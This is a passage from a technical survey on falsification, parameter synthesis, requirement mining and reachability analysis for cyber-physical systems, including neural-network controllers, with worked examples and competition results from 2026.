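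### The scale problem

For AT6a, the robustness is the larger of two numbers: the peak engine speed minus 3,000, and 35 minus the car's peak speed in the first four seconds. The requirement is violated only when both are negative, which means the car exceeds 35 within four seconds while its engine stays below 3,000 rpm.

The drive in the example, with a peak engine speed of 3,500 rpm and a peak car speed of 36, has a robustness of 500. The robustness would also be 500 if the car had stayed at 10 with the same peak engine speed. Since 35 minus the car's speed can never exceed 35, the car's speed has no effect on the robustness until the peak engine speed falls below 3,035 rpm. Until then, the robustness can only guide the optimiser towards lower engine speeds, and the obvious way to lower the engine speed is to ease off the throttle, which also slows the car.

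Robustness can also mislead the search near the threshold. A drive in which engine speed peaks at 2,900 rpm and car speed at 20 has a robustness of 15. One with peaks of 3,050 rpm and 33 has a robustness of 50, so the optimiser ranks it worse, even though it is arguably closer to a violation. This masking of one signal by another is called the scale problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also makes the search depend on the choice of units. If AT6a measured engine speed in revolutions per hour, the earlier example's robustness would be 30,000, and the car's speed would affect robustness only once the engine was within 0.6 rpm of its limit.

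Rescaling the signals to similar sizes does not reliably help. ForeSee's developers tried it with Breach on the requirement that speed stay below 135 and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. They got the worst results when they multiplied the speed by 100, which brings both signals into the thousands, and the best when they scaled it down instead.

Zhang and colleagues built a different remedy on top of Breach. Their method treats the two halves of a formula like two slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round it chooses one half and tries to lower only that half's robustness, favouring the half where it has made more progress relative to the size of the earlier values. The method covers formulas of the form "always (φ and ψ)" or "always (φ or ψ)". AT6a does not have this form, because each half has its own "always".

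### How ForeSee separates the signals

ForeSee, which is also built on Breach, handles more general formulas. According to Khandait and colleagues, it uses QB-robustness, a measure that combines ordinary robustness with yes-or-no satisfaction and so avoids comparing margins from different parts of a formula.

For AT6a, ForeSee can compute a numerical robustness for the engine-speed half and check only whether the trajectory satisfies the speed half. If the speed half holds, the implication is true and the QB-robustness is infinite. Otherwise, the QB-robustness is the peak engine speed minus 3,000. The drive that peaks at 3,500 rpm and a speed of 36 then scores 500, while the one that peaks at 3,500 rpm and a speed of 10 scores infinity. Minimising the score now favours the faster drive and, among drives that reach 35 in time, those with lower peak engine speeds.

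ForeSee can also do the reverse, measuring the vehicle-speed half and only checking the engine-speed half. Every drive that reaches 3,000 rpm then scores infinity, and the optimiser tries to raise the vehicle speed in the remaining drives. Either way, a negative score proves that the trajectory violates AT6a.

ForeSee learns during the search which choice works better, since this is hard to know in advance. It arranges the parts of the formula in a tree whose branches end in single predicates, and explores the tree by Monte Carlo tree search. On each visit to a branch, ForeSee runs CMA-ES for ten generations and records the fraction by which the score has fallen as the reward. It returns more often to branches with larger rewards but still tries the others occasionally. Because the reward is a fraction, the units of the signals do not affect it.

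ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements, each involving at least two signals. ForeSee found violations in more trials than Breach on 25 of them. It did clearly worse on one, where a violation needed several conditions to fail together and all of them were hard to break. No single branch was the right one, and the time spent comparing branches brought no benefit.

### Results of the 2026 competition

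Breach did not enter the 2026 falsification competition, but ForeSee runs on it and another entrant, FlexiFal, uses it to compute robustness. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organisers independently checked most of the submitted inputs.

Among the entrants, ARIsTEO and FlexiFal replace the system with an approximation that takes less computation, use it to find promising inputs, and test those on the real model. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes FlexiFal's approximations, which are neural networks or decision trees; the competition runs used decision trees. ATheNA adds hints from an engineer to the robustness, and ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the robustness to choose the next input. Of the two first-time entrants, CRLFal uses reinforcement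 learning and GLLMPro gets inputs from a large language model.

The table covers the part of the competition where the rules prescribed the form of the input signals. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. AT2 requires the engine speed to stay below 4,750 rpm for 10 seconds. AT6b and AT6c have the same engine condition as AT6a, but AT6b limits the vehicle speed to 50 for 8 seconds and AT6c limits it to 65 for 20 seconds. AFC27 requires a fuel controller to bring the air-fuel ratio close to its target within a second of a sudden throttle change and keep it there until five seconds after the change.

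| Method | AT1 | AT2 | AT6a | AT6b | AT6c | AFC27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (156.6) | 10 (472.2) | 10 (326.8) | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (22.2) | 10 (269.9) | 4 (981.8) | 6 (568.3) | 10 (5.9) |
| ATheNA | 0 | 10 (83.4) | 10 (130.9) | 9 (293.6) | 10 (228.5) | 9 (242.2) |
| ConBO-LS | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (304.5) | 6 (782.2) | 9 (472.1) | 10 (101.8) |
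| FlexiFal | no result | 10 (64.0) | 10 (228.0) | 10 (265.0) | 10 (255.0) | 10 (32.6) |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (108.2) | 10 (252.4) | 10 (149.4) | 10 (2.5) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (33.8) | 10 (53.3) | 10 (34.6) | no result |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (30.7) | 9 (316.7) | 8 (239.1) | 10 (1.3) |

Random testing succeeded in every trial on four of the six requirements, so success on those four is weak evidence of a search method's quality. On AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, where the scale problem arises, ForeSee needed between 46% and 69% as many simulations as random testing, a moderate gain. On AT2, ForeSee failed in three trials, while random testing never failed and needed about 19 simulations. AT2 involves a single signal, so ForeSee has no branches to choose between, and its optimiser may have settled in an unpromising region.

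ForeSee did best on the powertrain model. It violated AFC27 after 2.5 simulations on average, whereas random testing found no violation in 15,000. On AFC33, which limits the air-fuel error at high throttle, ForeSee found a violation in its first simulation in all ten trials, while FlexiFal needed 170 simulations. Random testing, ARIsTEO and ATheNA all failed to find one. Khandait and colleagues do not explain how ForeSee found the violation immediately.

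The organisers declined to name a winner, and the figures are not strictly comparable. ConBO-LS had one budget of 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on a model, and its results date from 2025. FlexiFal's developers chose some settings by trial and error. ATheNA's developers worked out their hints by studying each model. For AT1 they rewarded high throttle and low braking, yet all ten trials on it failed. The validation confirmed only eight of FlexiFal's ten violations of AFC27. It also rejected some of ARIsTEO's, because the file format had rounded throttle values just below the limit of 61.2 up to 61.2.

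A separate part of the competition let entrants choose the form of the input signals. CRLFal and FlexiFal handled only the prescribed form, and their developers copied the same figures from one results table to the other, so this part adds no evidence about either tool. ForeSee's figures for the car model are also identical in both tables.

### Reinforcement learning and language models as searchers

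CRLFal was the most consistent tool on the car model. It found violations of all ten requirements in every trial, even though its developers had limited it to 100 simulations per trial, and its averages ranged from 13 to 53 simulations. Most falsification tools choose a whole input signal and get one number when the simulation ends. CRLFal uses a neural network to choose the input piece by piece while the simulation runs. After each piece, the network receives a reward that reflects how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation, so it can learn from every part of a run. The simulation counts don't include the network's training time.

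GLLMPro sends GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the input signals, and the robustness of earlier attempts. GPT-5 returns up to eight candidate inputs at a time, and GLLMPro discards invalid and duplicate candidates before simulating the rest. On AT1 and AT2, the first simulation violated the requirement in all ten trials. GPT-5 can infer from the name "throttle" that this input makes a car go faster, which gives it a reason to try full throttle first that a numerical optimiser lacks.

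This advantage shrinks when the right input is less obvious. On AT6b, GLLMPro used about 480 simulations per success, roughly the same as random testing, assuming its one failed trial ran to the limit. The same calculation gives about 610 on AT6c, compared with 327 for random testing. The car model and its requirements have also been public for years, so GPT-5's training data may have included discussions of them.

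In LLM-Falsifier, a separate tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the language model's prompts also include the output signals of earlier simulations and the moment at which each came closest to violating the requirement, or violated it most. For the near miss on AT1, that moment is at 20 seconds, when the car was still 0.4 short of the limit. LLM-Falsifier proposes one input at a time and needs no initial samples. On the competition's 2025 test problems, it needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools for 14 of 21 requirements, and for six requirements its first simulation typically produced a violation.

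## Finding safe parameter values

A falsification tool looks for one input or parameter value that breaks a requirement. But a designer often needs to know all the parameter values that keep the system safe, and finding them is called parameter synthesis. For the quadrotor, this would mean finding which combinations of initial speed and thrust let it clear the hill.

Donzé and colleagues define the problem for a box P of parameter values, a bad set B and a time horizon T, and they count uncertain initial values as parameters. A solution divides P into a safe part, where no value leads to B by time T, an unsafe part, where every value does, and an uncertain part, which contains the rest. Calling all of P uncertain would satisfy this definition, so they also require a precision δ, meaning that the uncertain part may consist only of boxes at most δ wide that cover the border between safe and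 unsafe values.

### Breach's algorithm step by step

The 2009 algorithm keeps a list of uncertain boxes, which at first contains only P. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box off the list and halve each of its sides. With two parameters, this gives four sub-boxes.
2. Simulate the system from the centre of each sub-box and extrapolate with the sensitivity matrix to estimate where the rest of the sub-box leads.
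3. Check whether the extrapolation from the old centre roughly agrees with the one from the new centre. If the disagreement could exceed a chosen tolerance, put the sub-box back on the list.
4. Otherwise, compare the estimate with B. If it misses B at all times up to T, label the sub-box safe. If the whole estimate lies inside B at some moment, label it unsafe. If neither holds, put the sub-box back on the list.
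5. Stop when the list is empty or no box on it is wider than δ.

The algorithm always ends because every split halves the boxes. The printed pseudocode differs from these steps in two places, probably by mistake. It requires the estimate to lie inside B during the whole time span, which is impossible if the system starts outside B, and its loop does not stop when the list is empty. The paper's definitions and text give the correct rules.

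For non-linear equations, none of the labels is proven for a whole sub-box, because each is extrapolated from the centre. An "unsafe" label does show that the centre itself is unsafe, up to numerical error. The simulated state is in the middle of the estimate from the new centre, so if that estimate lies inside B, the simulated trajectory has entered B.

### The running example as a synthesis problem

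We return to dx/dt = 1 + x², with x(0) between 0 and 0.5, a time horizon of 0.1 and the bad set x ≥ 0.63. The solution formula shows that initial values below about 0.4982 are safe and the rest are unsafe. We suppose that Breach has a tolerance of 0.01 and a precision of 0.001, and uses the estimate from the new centre.

The first split gives the sub-boxes [0, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.5], and both pass the reliability test. The estimate for the lower sub-box ends at 0.3577, so that sub-box is safe. The estimate for the upper one ends at 0.6302, just inside the bad set, so Breach puts that sub-box back on the list. In the next two rounds, the estimate for the uppermost sub-box ends at 0.6316 and then at 0.6319, approaching the true value of 0.6320. After nine rounds, one uncertain box remains, from 0.49805 to 0.49902. Breach has labelled everything below it safe and everything above it unsafe, and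 every label is correct. This takes 19 simulations, while simulating every box of that width would take 512.

The result was nearly wrong, though. With the bad set x ≥ 0.631, Breach would have stopped after the first round and labelled the entire interval safe, including the unsafe values above 0.4991. Every estimate in this example is too low, so Breach may label an unsafe value safe, but any sub-box it labels unsafe is unsafe. If the final state curved downwards as a function of x(0), the estimates would be too high, and a user who has only a simulator may not know which way the curve bends.

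### The quadrotor experiment

Donzé and colleagues tried the algorithm on the quadrotor, which they had modelled in Simulink, a block-diagram program for designing control systems. Breach converted the model to C code and extracted the differential equations, guards and mode changes from it. The model has many possible parameters, such as the quadrotor's mass and the safety distances in the supervisor, but the experiment varied only the initial speed and the thrust. The terrain was a hill shaped like a sine curve.

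Breach ran 3,642 simulations in 55 seconds on a laptop. Most of them were close to the curve that separates parameter combinations where the craft clears the hill from those where it crashes. A full grid at the same precision would have needed 262,144 simulations, 72 times as many.

The paper gives the final precision as 0.001 for speed and 0.0004 for thrust, but the speed figure doesn't fit the size of the grid. The number 262,144 is 512 × 512, and dividing each range into 512 parts gives boxes that extend about 0.01 in speed and 0.0004 in thrust on either side of their centres. The 0.001 is probably a misprint for 0.01. The team did not run the full grid, so the experiment measures how much work the algorithm saves but not how many of its labels are wrong.

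### Why the cost grows with the number of parameters

The saving arises because the border has one dimension fewer than the parameter space. With two parameters the border is a curve, so halving the width of the boxes roughly doubles the number along the border but quadruples the number in the full grid. With three parameters the border is a surface, and the number of boxes along it quadruples. Each split also produces more sub-boxes, eight with three parameters and 16 with four.

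If the border passes through only one box in each column of the grid, nine halvings, as in the quadrotor experiment, take about 2,000 simulations with two parameters, 700,000 with three and 307 million with four. At that experiment's rate of 66 simulations per second, these would take half a minute, three hours and 54 days. Donzé and colleagues call this exponential growth the algorithm's main limitation. Additional state variables add much less time because they only slow down each simulation.

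### Proving that a sub-box is safe

Keeping the splitting but replacing each simulation with a flowpipe gives proofs instead of estimates. Flow* needs no special method for parameters, because a parameter p can be treated as an extra state variable with dp/dt = 0 and its range included in the initial set. *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Real-Time Programs using Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (2020) uses the same technique for programs with clocks, and treats parameter synthesis as a special case of finding the largest safe set of initial states.

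If the flowpipe for a sub-box misses the bad set, every value in the sub-box is safe. If the flowpipe lies entirely inside the bad set at some moment, every value is unsafe. Otherwise the sub-box is split again or stays uncertain.

In the running example, one Flow* flowpipe already settles most of the interval without any splitting. The order-4 Taylor model from the earlier calculation puts the state at time 0.1 at no more than

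0.1003 + 1.01x₀ + 0.1x₀² + 0.0051.

This bound is below 0.63 for every x₀ below 0.4951, so all those values are safe. In a hybrid system, merging segments at a jump means the polynomial is no longer expressed in terms of the starting values, so splitting is more reliable there.

Splitting also gives a more precise result here. For the sub-box from 0.4961 to 0.4980, a new order-4 Taylor model centred on the sub-box has an upper bound of about 0.6299, just below the bad set. The table compares the results for boxes about 0.001 wide.

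| Method | Safe | Undecided | Unsafe | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, 19 simulations | 0 to 0.4980 | 0.4980 to 0.4990 | 0.4990 to 0.5 | No |
| Flow*, one flowpipe | 0 to 0.4951 | 0.4951 to 0.5 | None | Yes |
| Flow*, one flowpipe per sub-box | 0 to 0.4980 | 0.4980 to 0.4990 | 0.4990 to 0.5 | Yes |

Flow* can err only by leaving too much undecided. A loose enclosure lowers the edge of the proved region from 0.4982, but no enclosure can raise it, because the flowpipe of a sub-box that contains an unsafe value always overlaps the bad set. In general, the edge that Breach finds can fall on either side of the true one.

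*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang et al., 2021) applies this kind of splitting to initial states. Its algorithm cuts the initial set into equal parts and keeps each part for which an enclosing tool can prove that the system reaches its goal and avoids the bad set. It then cuts the remaining parts more finely. For one controller of a Van der Pol oscillator, the proved region covered 60% of the original box.

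A sensitivity method can also give proofs if it has bounds on the sensitivity matrix over the whole sub-box, not just a value at the centre. *Sampled-data reachability analysis using sensitivity and mixed-monotonicity* (2018) builds an enclosure from such bounds, and the computation grows at most linearly with the number of state variables. Finding the bounds is the hard part. Estimating them from samples loses the guarantee, and the recommended number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

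### Sapo: solving for the parameters directly

For some systems, a tool can calculate a region of safe parameters without splitting. *Sapo* (Dreossi, 2016) presents such a tool for discrete-time systems in which each new state is a polynomial in the old state and depends linearly on the parameters. The tool accepts requirements in STL.

Sapo uses Bernstein coefficients, which are calculated from a polynomial's ordinary coefficients. On the interval from 0 to 1, a polynomial never exceeds its largest Bernstein coefficient. If the Bernstein coefficients depend linearly on the parameters, requiring every coefficient to be at most zero gives linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly.

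The running example shows how this works. Add a parameter p to the equation, dx/dt = 1 + px², and replace the equation with one step of length 0.1:

x₁ = x₀ + 0.1(1 + px₀²).

The requirement is x₁ ≤ 0.63 for all x₀ between 0 and 0.5. Writing x₀ = 0.5u, so that u runs from 0 to 1, turns it into

−0.53 + 0.5u + 0.025pu² ≤ 0.

The three Bernstein coefficients of the left side are −0.53, −0.28 and −0.03 + 0.025p. All are at most zero when p ≤ 1.2, so this is the safe region.

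However, the proof covers only the discrete steps. With p = 1, the step takes x₀ = 0.5 to 0.625, which is safe, while the true solution of the differential equation reaches 0.632, which is unsafe. Sapo's guarantee is therefore fully convincing only when the model is discrete to begin with, or when someone bounds the discretisation error separately.

Dreossi tested Sapo mainly on models of epidemics. In one with two parameters, the infection rate lay between 0.18 and 0.20 and the recovery rate between 0.05 and 0.06. The requirement was that at most 44% of the population be infected at any time from step 50 to 100. Sapo took 0.83 seconds to cut the rectangle of parameter values down to a region that meets this requirement. It took 6.27 seconds on an influenza model with four variables and two parameters over 50 steps, and at most 0.14 seconds on an Ebola model with five variables and four parameters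 over 15 steps. Sapo did not support jumps between modes at the time, and Dreossi left a comparison with Flow* to future work.

In *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using Delta-Decisions*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014) used a constraint solver to find parameter values for hybrid models. The solver either proves that no value in a range produces a given behaviour or reports that some value would do so if the constraints were relaxed by a small amount δ. They applied it to two strongly non-linear models of the electrical activity of heart cells, used the results to choose between the models, and identified parameter ranges related to heart disorders.

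### Finding one setting instead of a whole region

Often an engineer needs only one setting that works. When there are many parameters, finding one is much easier than mapping the border between safe and unsafe values, because a search can move towards a good setting directly.

Wang and colleagues used enclosures of the reachable set to tune the two gains of a cruise controller. The controlled car starts 122 to 124 units behind another and must never come within 120 units of it. It travels at a speed of 48 to 52, while the car ahead travels at 40. The algorithm shifts the gains slightly in both directions, computes an enclosure for each version, and measures how far the enclosures are from the unsafe set and how much they overlap the goal. It then moves the gains in the better direction. On average, it found gains it could verify after about 62 updates, whereas gains from a standard design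 method were unsafe in 27% of 500 simulations. The proof covers only the moments when the controller samples the state, 0.1 time units apart, and not the motion in between.

Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, combine fast simulation with a final proof. Their method simulates 128 random settings from many initial states and keeps those with the best worst-case robustness. It then improves these settings by gradient descent, focusing on the 5% of initial states with the lowest robustness and revisiting states that violated the requirement earlier. Because robustness has many kinks, the method smooths the search by adding a small neural network to the differential equation during training, and penalises the network's size so that it fades out. Finally, CORA encloses the reachable set of the original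 equation with the best setting and checks the enclosure against the STL formula.

| System | State variables | Parameters | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 5 s |
| Gene network | 6 | 18 | 25 s |
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model | 7 | 14 | 20 s |

CORA verified the final setting for all three systems. The enzyme model is a standard test problem for verification tools. Its fourth variable must stay below 4.5, which the new parameters ensure and the usual ones do not. But often only a few of the starting settings led to success. On the gene network, only one of 12 did, even after extra training.

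Eighteen parameters are far too many for repeated halving, since halving each parameter's range just once would produce 262,144 sub-boxes. The proof covers a box of initial states but only one parameter vector, so it does not show how far an engineer can move a parameter before the system fails. A map of the safe region would show this.

In *Learning Biomolecular Models using Signal Temporal Logic*, Krasowski, Palanques-Tost and colleagues (2024) use STL formulas in place of measurements, which are often scarce in biology. Experts describe how a network of molecules should behave, and a genetic algorithm searches for a network structure that fits. Beaudin and colleagues note that this earlier approach checks only simulated trajectories and gives no guarantee.

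### Mining the requirement itself

So far the requirement has been fixed and the system's parameters unknown. In requirement mining, the system is fixed and the unknowns are constants in the requirement, such as the highest speed a car can reach. Jin, Donzé and colleagues developed the method with Toyota in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2013) because engineers' requirements are often vague or missing, especially for old controller code.

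The user supplies a template, which is an STL formula with unknown constants. For example, □[0,4] (v < π) states that the speed v stays below some limit π for four seconds. Breach finds the tightest constants for which the formula holds in all the simulations so far, and a falsification tool then searches for a simulation that violates the resulting formula. If the tool finds one, the algorithm adds it to the collection and recomputes the constants. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the formula.

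The four-second drive from the previous section peaks at a speed of 36, so the tightest limit it satisfies is just above 36. Breach can find this limit by binary search, because a drive that stays below one limit also stays below every higher one. Starting from a range of 0 to 200, it needs 11 checks to narrow the limit down to within 0.1. The falsification tool would then search for a drive that exceeds this limit.

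Binary search works only if changing a constant in one direction always makes the formula easier to satisfy. Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether this holds for every template. But they translated templates into logic and gave them to the solver Z3, which settled each of four examples in 0.13 seconds or less.

They tested the method on a car with an automatic transmission, once with S-TaLiRo as the falsification tool and once with Breach. With two unknown constants, there can be many tightest pairs of values, so the user chooses which constant to tighten first.

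| Template | Result with S-TaLiRo | Simulations | Result with Breach | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and engine speed stay below two limits | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 255 | 155 mph, 4,858 rpm | 496 |
| Car cannot reach 100 mph within a time τ while engine speed stays below π (π first) | 3,278 rpm, 49.9 s | 9,519 | 3,273 rpm, 49.9 s | 709 |
| The same template (τ first) | 12.2 s, 4,997 rpm | 18,284 | 12.2 s, 4,997 rpm | 411 |
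| Car stays in second gear for at least τ | 1.79 s | 130 | 0.10 s | 1,015 |

The last row shows why mining a requirement does not prove it. After more than five hours of searching, S-TaLiRo had found no violation of the claim that the car stays in second gear for at least 1.79 seconds. Breach disproved the claim by finding a run in which the car passed through second gear in about a tenth of a second, on the way from first to third. Jin and colleagues do not conclude that Breach is the better tool, because they could shape the input signals in Breach in ways that their version of S-TaLiRo did not allow.

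Their other test was a Toyota model of the air system of a diesel engine, with more than 4,000 Simulink blocks. They first searched for the highest peak of the intake pressure. S-TaLiRo refuted the algorithm's first seven candidates but could not refute the eighth, and the search took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours. They then tried to mine the pressure's settling time, which kept growing until it nearly reached the end of the simulation, because S-TaLiRo had found an input that made the pressure oscillate. The designers confirmed that this was a real bug, and the team traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table. To find the bug with an ordinary falsification run, someone would have had to suspect the oscillation and describe it in a formula first.

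*Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification* (Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by Toyota and Berkeley, combines mining with model checking, which examines the controller's software exhaustively. Recent work mines requirements from recorded data as well as from models. *Video2STL* (2026) fits the constants in STL templates to recordings of expert movement and uses the resulting formulas to train robots. *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) replaces templates with a neural network that proposes whole formulas to separate good trajectories from bad ones. The best formulas made no errors on the test data, but the network can produce invalid formulas when its input is unlike its training data.

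These formulas, like those from 2013, summarise the behaviour in the data and may not hold for new trajectories. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for wireless networks by adding a statistical test that uses calibrated thresholds to accept or reject each learned formula.

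## Enclosing systems with neural-network controllers

A neural-network controller is a trained network that computes a system's control input from its state. Training uses sampled situations to set the network's parameters, which can number in the thousands, compared with two gains for the cruise controller in the previous section. To prove that such a controller is safe, a tool has to enclose the trajectories of the whole control loop, including the network.

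### The loop

The controlled system, called the plant, follows a differential equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control input. The network reads x at times 0, δ, 2δ and so on. At each reading it computes u = κ(x), and the plant uses this value until the next reading.

The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to each result to get the output of one neuron. The usual activation functions are ReLU, max(0, z); the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ); and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(z).

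A control loop with a ReLU network is a hybrid system, because each neuron switches between outputting zero and passing its input on. Converting the network directly would require a mode for each combination of neuron states, and 40 neurons can have up to 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) therefore rules out direct conversion as usually too computationally demanding. Tools enclose the network's output instead. For each control period, they take the set of possible states when the controller reads the plant, enclose the control values that the network computes from that set, and enclose the plant's motion under those values. The final set of one period is the initial set of the next.

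Flow* can handle the plant with the Taylor models described earlier, since u is constant within a period. Enclosing the control values is the hard part.

### What an interval loses

The simplest enclosure of the network is an interval that contains all its outputs. It is sound, but it does not record which state leads to which control value. Two lines are enough to show the effect:

dx/dt = u

u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x)

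The second line is a network with two ReLU neurons whose output is always −x. With a control period of 0.1, a state x becomes 0.9x by the next reading. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range shrinks by 10% each period.

The interval method bounds u between −1 and 1, so the next state lies in [−1, 1] + 0.1·[−1, 1] = [−1.1, 1.1]. This interval includes the state reached from x = 1 with u = 1, although the network outputs −1 there. The enclosure therefore grows by 10% each period. After 25 periods it runs from −10.8 to 10.8, while the true range is −0.07 to 0.07.

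Huang and colleagues met the same problem with a two-variable plant and a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. When they used intervals for the network and Flow* for the plant, the enclosure grew out of control within 25 control steps. With a method that kept the link between state and control, they proved that the system reaches its goal after 35 steps.

### Verisig: the network as a hybrid system

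One way to keep the link is to turn the network into differential equations that Flow* can analyse together with the plant. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, did this for sigmoid and tanh networks. Let z be the input to a sigmoid neuron, and let s(t) be the sigmoid of t·z. Then

ds/dt = z·s·(1 − s), with s(0) = 1/2,

and at t = 1, s equals the neuron's output. For z = 2, for example, s rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The right-hand side is a polynomial, which suits Flow*, and tanh satisfies a similar equation.

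Verisig converts a network with L layers of N neurons each into a hybrid system with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. A jump from one layer's mode to the next applies the weights. The plant's state must stay constant while the network's modes run. The conversion is exact, so all the over-approximation comes from the reachability tool.

Ivanov and colleagues verified a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill, and another that steers a quadrotor past obstacles. They also compared Verisig with a method that replaces each sigmoid with linear pieces and solves an optimisation problem. The optimisation method was faster for small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly. Verisig has more difficulty with wide layers, since 100 neurons per layer add 200 variables to the Taylor models.

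They also studied the network without the plant. Whether its outputs can enter a given set is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions. For deeper networks, it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials, is true.

### Sherlock and ReachNN: a polynomial in place of the network

Another approach replaces the network with a polynomial P and a bound ε on the error, so that u lies in P(x) + [−ε, ε] for every state in the current set. Inserting the Taylor model of the state into P gives a Taylor model of u in the same variables, which preserves the dependence of u on the state. Souradeep Dutta and two of Flow*'s developers, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, did this in 2019 with the tool Sherlock, which uses piecewise polynomials and works only for ReLU networks.

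ReachNN accepts any network whose output changes at a bounded rate, including networks that mix activation functions. It builds P from the network's outputs at grid points. For one input, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the polynomial of degree d is

P(x) = Σ κ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. This is the Bernstein polynomial of κ.

Huang and colleagues give two error bounds, both of which use a Lipschitz constant L of the network. The network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For one input with a range of width w, the first bound is Lw/(2√d). For the second, ReachNN divides the input range into cells and compares P with the network at the centre of each. This bound is the largest difference found plus L times the width of a cell, or L times the length of its diagonal if there are several inputs.

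In the two-line example, L is 1, w is 2, and the polynomial of degree 1 is exactly −x. The first bound is still ±1, which is too loose for the enclosure to shrink. The second bound, with 200 cells, is ±0.01, and the next enclosure runs from −0.901 to 0.901. Breach also extrapolates from samples, but ReachNN's result is a proof because L limits how much the network's output can change between samples.

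ReachNN is slow even for small systems, and the number of cells it uses grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On four plants with ReLU controllers, it took between 7 and 78 times as long as Sherlock, and up to 53 minutes. On three plants with sigmoid controllers, ReachNN succeeded every time, while Verisig succeeded only once, taking 27 seconds where ReachNN took 1,467. ReachNN failed on some of the tanh and mixed networks because its error bounds were too wide.

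### POLAR and CROWN-Reach: working through the layers

*POLAR* (2021) passes Taylor models through the network one layer at a time. For smooth activation functions it can use Taylor polynomials. ReLU has a kink at zero, where no Taylor polynomial exists, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial in the single variable z. This avoids a grid over all the network's inputs. For z between −1 and 1, for example, the Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 gives

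max(0, z) = (z + 1)²/4 − e, with e between 0 and 0.25.

Substituting this into the two-line example cancels the squares and leaves u = −x ± 0.25, so the next enclosure is [−0.925, 0.925].

POLAR also limits the wrapping effect in the remainder intervals by keeping the remainders in symbolic form, which lets it combine the matrices of successive layers before applying them to the error. Suppose two layers each replace a pair of numbers with their sum and difference, and ignore the activation functions. An error of up to 0.1 in each number then grows to 0.2, whereas interval arithmetic applied layer by layer would give 0.4. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents a faster version that runs on several processor cores.

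CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, first entered the ARCH competition in 2024, according to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024). It uses Flow* for the plant and CROWN for the network. CROWN was originally a method for verifying networks on their own. It works backwards from the network's output and bounds it between two linear functions of the inputs.

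*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that this combination is attractive because passing Taylor models through a network is often too loose at order 1 and too slow at higher orders, whereas CROWN's bounds are often much tighter for moderate extra computation. If the upper and lower functions have the same slope, they form a Taylor model of order 1. In the example, max(0, z) lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. This puts u within 0.5 of −x, and the next enclosure runs from −0.95 to 0.95.

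The table compares the methods on the example, assuming that each period starts from the range at the end of the last one.

| Enclosure of the network | Control value in the first period | Range after 1 period | Range after 25 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −x | ±0.9 | ±0.07 |
| Interval | between −1 and 1 | ±1.1 | ±10.8 |
| Linear bounds, as in CROWN | −x ± 0.5 | ±0.95 | ±0.28 |
| Quadratic for each neuron, as in POLAR | −x ± 0.25 | ±0.925 | ±0.14 |
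| Polynomial for the whole network, as in ReachNN | −x ± 0.01 | ±0.901 | ±0.07 |

Even the linear bounds, which leave the control value uncertain by ±0.5, are enough to show that the controller pushes the state back towards zero. The order of the last three rows means little for real networks, because this network's output is a straight line, which is ideal for ReachNN.

CROWN-Reach also splits the initial set into boxes, which it analyses in parallel, and runs random simulations to look for violations.

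### The 2026 competition

ARCH has a separate category for neural-network control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report: Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server, which had a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Only CROWN-Reach was built on Flow*. CORA encloses states in polynomial zonotopes, which generalise zonotopes and can have curved edges. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and immrax combines intervals or polytopes with CROWN's bounds.

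The next table gives the full results of CORA and CROWN-Reach. In TORA, a rotating weight has to steady a cart attached to a spring. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The number in each VerticalCAS row is the initial vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft in feet per second.

| Benchmark | CORA | Time | CROWN-Reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved | 3.2 s | proved | 2.9 s |
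| TORA, stay in a box | proved | 9.0 s | proved | 2.9 s |
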